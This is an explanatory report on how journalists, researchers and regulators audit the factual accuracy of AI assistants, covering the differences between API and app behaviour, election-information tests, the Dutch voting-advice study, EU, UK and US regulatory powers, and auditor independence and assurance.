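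Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Google also criticized the use of one AI to grade another. Oumi checked its judges by hand, but only on a small sample, which for HallOumi included 25 accurate overviews. Webb identifies the model that judged correctness as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.

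The objection about wrong answers in the benchmark's key has some force. Google's researchers dropped 12% of the questions they checked, mostly because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. Oumi's error rate was 9%, so errors in the key could account for a noticeable part of it. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified are within about three points of each other. But Haas and colleagues deliberately kept harder questions to make up for the ones they cleaned, so similar scores don't show that the original key was sound.

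Bad answer keys matter less for the comparison between rounds. Both rounds included the same faulty questions, so these can't easily explain a six-point improvement.

Google was also right that the questions are unusual, which especially weakens the article's most striking claim, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions, and neither is likely. The true number could still be very large, but it can't be estimated from this test.

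*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used 55,393 real trending searches and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of claims, compared with 33% in Oumi's study. The studies differed in their methods as well as their questions, so the questions may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply Oumi's figures to everyday searches.

The Star reports that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's tests, and that Google replied that AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results first. Gemini 3's error rate in those tests is about three times the rate Oumi found in the overviews.

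### Benchmarks and journalists' audits compared

Oumi's test applied a benchmark's questions and automated marking to a product that people use. The table compares three benchmarks in their normal form with the EBU and BBC's study.

| | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS | AA-Omniscience | EBU and BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Hired writers, then filtering by Google | Users' interests, hired writers and software | Software working from authoritative publications | Popular searches and widely covered news stories |
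| Standard of truth | Answer key | Answer key, supplied document or list of facts about an image | Answer key | Journalists' judgment, given the facts that day |
| Unit | Short answer | Short answer or whole response | Short answer | Whole response |
| Marker | Language model | Language models | Language model | 271 journalists |
| Evidence of reliability | Google's recheck of the keys and Epoch AI's separate runs | Human checks of short-answer keys and comparisons of judges with people | Repeat runs and matching public and private scores | Second check of significant issues, but no agreement coefficient |
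| Product tested | Model without search | Model, with a shared search engine in one test | Model without search | Free consumer assistants |

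## Access to the product and the powers of regulators

An audit with good questions and careful coders can still describe the wrong product if it tests the API instead of the app. Outsiders can't see all the instructions and settings that a company adds to its app, but they can test the app and record the conditions. Regulators can demand some of the information that outsiders can't see.

### How much the app differs from the API

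In spring 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the consumer website and the API (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). They asked questions from nine benchmarks five times each, with memory and, where possible, web search switched off. Their software submitted each question by both routes within seconds of each other, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one.

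Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, but the gap varied widely between tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, while some other systems did better on the website. For the five systems whose hidden instructions have circulated publicly, the average gap, regardless of direction, was 6.5 points. Adding those instructions to the API requests reduced it only to 6.4, and changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close it. Auditors therefore can't count on reproducing the app's behavior by adjusting their API requests.

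Small differences between systems often did not hold across both the API and the website. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation between the API ranking and the website ranking was only 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. An API test can probably identify a much less accurate assistant, but it is a poor way to choose between two good ones.

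The companies don't reveal whether the website and the API run exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from different models. Because the team tried to keep search off, its results can't show the size of the gap for questions about the news.

With search on, the app and the API cite different sources. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 health questions to GPT-5.4, three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. Two answers to the same question shared only 17–18% of their cited pages when they came through the same route, and 10.9% when they came through different routes. Even in the app, then, one response is weak evidence of which pages the next user will see. The medical content varied much less. The team did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the findings matter mainly for audits of sourcing.

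When an API copy is the only affordable option, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends also running a small manual test of the real chatbot to check that the copy behaves similarly.

### What to fix and record

An auditor who wants to describe what most people see should use the app with its default settings and record the following for every response.

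| Condition | What to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Route and subscription | Use the app on the tier that the audit is about | Free users may get a different model from paying ones |
| Model and mode | Record the name on the screen and the feature that answered | The feature selected may not be the one that responds |
| Search | Leave the default, and note whether the assistant searched | Some answers come from memory and others from the web |
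| Memory and custom instructions | Use a new account, or record what the account has stored | Earlier chats can change an answer |
| Location and language | Record the country, network and language settings | Search may favour local or English-language pages |
| Date, time and version | Put each question to every assistant at about the same time | Companies can update a product without changing its name |
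| Evidence | Save the full response and every cited page the same day | Pages change or disappear before coders read them |

Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's health feature for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42, because the other eight concerned someone else's health. ChatGPT's copy button also omitted a short introduction shown above GPT-5.4's answers, so the team had to select the text by hand. Gemini's responses appear gradually, so the software in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in chatbots, had to read each response repeatedly until two readings matched. Otherwise it could have saved an incomplete answer, and coders might have blamed Gemini for what was missing.

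New accounts make a test easier to repeat, but few regular users have an empty history. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which real users' accounts gave different answers from a model with no history. *FORGETMENOT* used the apps partly because the APIs lacked long-term memory. An auditor can recruit real users, which is realistic but slow, or create artificial accounts and give each a history. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns that artificial accounts following fixed rules can behave too predictably, and proposes having AI agents run them. A sensible compromise for an accuracy audit is to ask most questions from new accounts and repeat some from volunteers' accounts.

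### The AI Democracy Projects' election test

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, tested five models on questions that American voters might ask. More than 40 people took part, including state and local election officials, journalists and AI researchers. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* explains that participants worked in teams of two to six and voted on whether each response was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased.

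The teams rated 130 responses, 26 from each model. Majorities judged 51% of the responses inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Llama 2 wrongly told Californians they could vote by text message, and that GPT-4 said people could wear a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, where the law forbids it. Four of the five models failed to mention that Nevada allows people to register on election day.

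GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its responses inaccurate, while Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral each exceeded 60%. GPT-4's rate is based on only 26 responses, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 38%, but its lead over those three is still convincing. The raters could also see which model had written each response.

The researchers had tested all five models through APIs. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI chatbot, not Llama 2. Google pointed out that the test had not used the Gemini app. Anthropic said that its new pop-up directing voters to TurboVote, a nonprofit's nonpartisan guide, would not appear in the API. Proof News replied that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters could use the same models without knowing it.

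Proof News then put six of the questions to the free consumer chatbots. It reported in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* that Meta AI answered every one with a link to a federal government website, and Gemini suggested a Google search. These responses gave little information, but none of it was false. ChatGPT and Claude never recommended the voting sites their makers had promised they would, though both now answered the Texas hat question correctly.

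Meta and Google were right that the API results were a poor guide to how their own chatbots handled voting questions. A company can add a rule to its app that changes nearly every answer on one sensitive subject, and an API test will miss it. But calling the results "meaningless" goes too far, because they still showed what developers were getting. Wang and colleagues later found that APIs were more accurate than apps on average, so a company cannot assume that its app is the more accurate of the two.

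The second test doesn't show how much the app itself improved the answers. Proof News had already sent the companies these questions and the experts' ratings. The models had also changed, with ChatGPT going from GPT-4 to the older GPT-3.5. The weaker model gave a better answer about the hat, which could mean that the app had useful safeguards or that OpenAI had corrected that answer.

### How companies could game an audit

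Besides fixing its answers to published questions, a company that recognizes the auditor could send the auditor's questions to a better model or allow more time for searching. None of the audits described here offers evidence that a company did this, but in several of them companies could have recognized the auditor. Proof News told the API providers that it was opening accounts for testing. The EBU and BBC named a participating broadcaster in nearly all their prompts, which they ran over two weeks, just after many of those broadcasters had unblocked the companies' crawlers.

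Private questions can reveal selective fixes, just as they can reveal leaked benchmarks. Suppose an auditor writes 200 questions, publishes half, and finds a 30% error rate on both halves. A year later, the assistant gets 8% of the published questions wrong and 26% of the private ones. Most of the apparent progress is then limited to the published questions, and the four-point improvement on the private ones could be chance.

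Held-back questions don't stay secret for long, because the company's servers receive every prompt. An auditor should treat a question as exposed once an assistant has answered it, and add some new questions each round.

Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts make it harder for the company to give the auditor special treatment. The auditor can buy subscriptions as any customer would, spread the questions over several people and networks, and leave its own name out of the prompts. It can also ask a few of the same questions at the same time from an account it has declared to the company. Comparing the answers would show whether the company treats the two kinds of account differently, provided the questions are repeated enough times to rule out normal variation.

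Companies can also detect auditors by how fast they send questions. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' bot defences. At that pace, an audit the size of the EBU and BBC's would take about 54 hours.

### Terms of service

Testing the app realistically may break the company's rules. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid automated use of a website even for research. The company could close the auditor's accounts, which would end a long-running audit, or threaten legal action. Typing every question by hand reduces this risk but limits the audit's size. Telling the company first also reduces the risk, but gives the company a chance to game the audit.

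In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour", promising not to sue people doing research in good faith or suspend their accounts. This would remove much of the risk to researchers, but a voluntary promise leaves the company to decide who qualifies.

Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies that offer health AI to the public to give researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. Such an API would make large audits much easier. Auditors would still need to compare its answers with those from ordinary accounts, since they would otherwise be relying on the company's claim that the two are the same.

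### The Dutch test of voting advice

A regulator can also run its own test. On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a study of chatbots as voting aids. The study compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters to parties by asking their views on policy.

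According to Firstpost, the AP built fictitious voters from those established tools and asked the chatbots to advise them. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that each chatbot had to name the three parties that best matched a voter's preferences, and that the AP used 1,500 voter profiles. Euronews (2025) instead gives 200 profiles for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for the 15 parties that won seats in 2023.

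Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%.

Those two parties were among the largest, but their popularity doesn't explain the result. If the profiles were spread evenly across 15 parties and a chatbot matched each one correctly, the two would come first in about 13% of cases. Some voters' views fit several parties almost equally well, so even a good tool's results would differ from that figure, but probably not by 40 points. The chatbots seem to have sorted voters into left and right and then named the best-known party on each side.

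The study is strong evidence of a bias in these chatbots' recommendations, but weaker evidence of how many votes they might have changed. Real voters may ask vaguer questions instead of giving a full policy profile, and most don't ask chatbots for voting advice. In a survey described by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of Dutch adults under 35 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

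The AP told voters not to rely on chatbots and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. It also argued that AI tools offering such advice should meet the EU's rules for high-risk systems, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Regulator Warns AI Chatbots Gave Misleading Voting Advice Ahead of Elections*. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued a report examining risks of using AI chatbots* lists the matter as concluded on the day the report came out. There is no sign of a fine or a binding order.

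The AP and the Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, have since turned to customer service chatbots. They asked for comments on new guidelines in spring 2026, and in November they said that these chatbots are often not good enough, according to Drimble's *ACM* (2026).

### What regulators can demand

The Dutch test required no legal powers, so a university or newspaper could have run it. It carried extra weight because of the AP's standing as a regulator. Regulators have a greater advantage when they can compel a company to hand over material that outsiders never see: a random sample of real questions and answers, the assistant's hidden instructions, the dates of every update, user complaints, and the company's own test results.

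An auditor with access to a company's conversation records could estimate how often users receive false information by drawing 1,000 recent conversations at random, removing personal details and having coders mark them for accuracy. Publishers can ask for these records, but they can't penalize a company that refuses.

#### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal. Burges Salmon, a law firm, says ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to be designated in this way.

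The new duties apply from January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public security and users' health, and undergo an independent audit every year. Violations can bring fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers will gain two kinds of access: those who pass vetting can request internal data to study systemic risks, while others have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vetted researchers could request samples of conversations, though privacy will limit what OpenAI can release. It is less clear how the public route would help an accuracy audit, because ChatGPT generates most of its answers only when someone asks a question.

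It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine find no such division in the decision, and suggest that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. This matters for accuracy because ChatGPT can answer one question from the web and the next from its training data, and users may not notice the difference. Under Stan's reading, the second answer could fall outside the rules.

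#### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has no close equivalent that covers accuracy. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said in 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers AI tools that search several websites. Ofcom can demand information from companies the Act covers. But the Act's main duties concern illegal content and the protection of children, so an assistant that gives the wrong rate for a welfare benefit would not normally breach them. A 2025 law allows ministers to set up data access for online safety researchers. Consumer law forbids misleading commercial claims, including false claims about how accurate a product is.

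The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a similar ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector scored 53% in testing on general text. The FTC objected to the unsupported claim, so a company that made no claim about accuracy would be harder to pursue on the same grounds.

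The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to study the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These inquiries could uncover evidence about false answers, but that doesn't appear to be their main purpose.

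#### Whether any rule sets an accuracy standard

None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for a general-purpose assistant. The EU's AI Act comes closest in wording. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, but it gives no figure and doesn't treat every chatbot as high-risk. European and British data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, which can help someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime but not someone who gets the wrong polling date.

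A single legal limit on error rates would be difficult to write, because a 5% cap, for example, would also have to specify the questions, the unit and the threshold for an error. Requiring companies to publish an error rate measured by a stated method, and having an auditor check it, would give users something to compare without setting a limit.

### Independence and assurance

Under the Digital Services Act, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. To limit this pressure, the Act bans fees that depend on the result and restricts other work for the same client. Publishers avoid the pressure by paying for their own audits, but they have commercial disputes with the companies they test. Full Fact notes that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was broad agreement on the need for independent auditors with access to companies'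 systems. That agreement does not settle who would appoint and pay the auditors.

An auditor with an interest in the result can still make it hard for itself to cheat by preregistering the test. Before the test starts, it publishes the codebook, the number of questions and the main error rate it will calculate, so that nobody can choose the most striking figure afterwards. The auditor can keep the questions secret by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file, which reveals nothing about the contents but later proves that nobody changed them.

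Critics can recalculate an audit's results if the auditor releases the responses and ratings. Proof News published its full dataset, so readers who think a majority vote is too lenient can apply a stricter rule. If one expert's objection were enough to count a response as inaccurate, the inaccurate share would rise from 51% to 63%.

Companies should also be able to reply before publication, because they may spot a factual mistake or know that the auditor tested the wrong product. The AI Democracy Projects sent each company its own model's responses with the experts' ratings and definitions. Sharing this evidence reveals the questions to the company, but an auditor can reduce the damage by waiting until all testing has finished and using new questions for any follow-up.

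Auditors can give two levels of assurance about a company's statements. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly interviews staff and reviews records, then reports having found nothing to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to say with high but not absolute confidence that the statement is right in all material respects. The EU's rules call for reasonable assurance in Digital Services Act audits, but the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has met its legal duties, not on whether its assistant's answers are true.

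Suppose a company states that 4% of its assistant's responses contain a significant error. For limited assurance, an auditor might read the codebook, ask how the company chose the sample and check the arithmetic. The auditor could find no problem with any of these even if the company's coders were too lenient. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might have independent coders mark 500 random responses from the company's logs. If they found significant errors in 40, the rate would be 8%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 11%, and the auditor could not approve the 4% figure.
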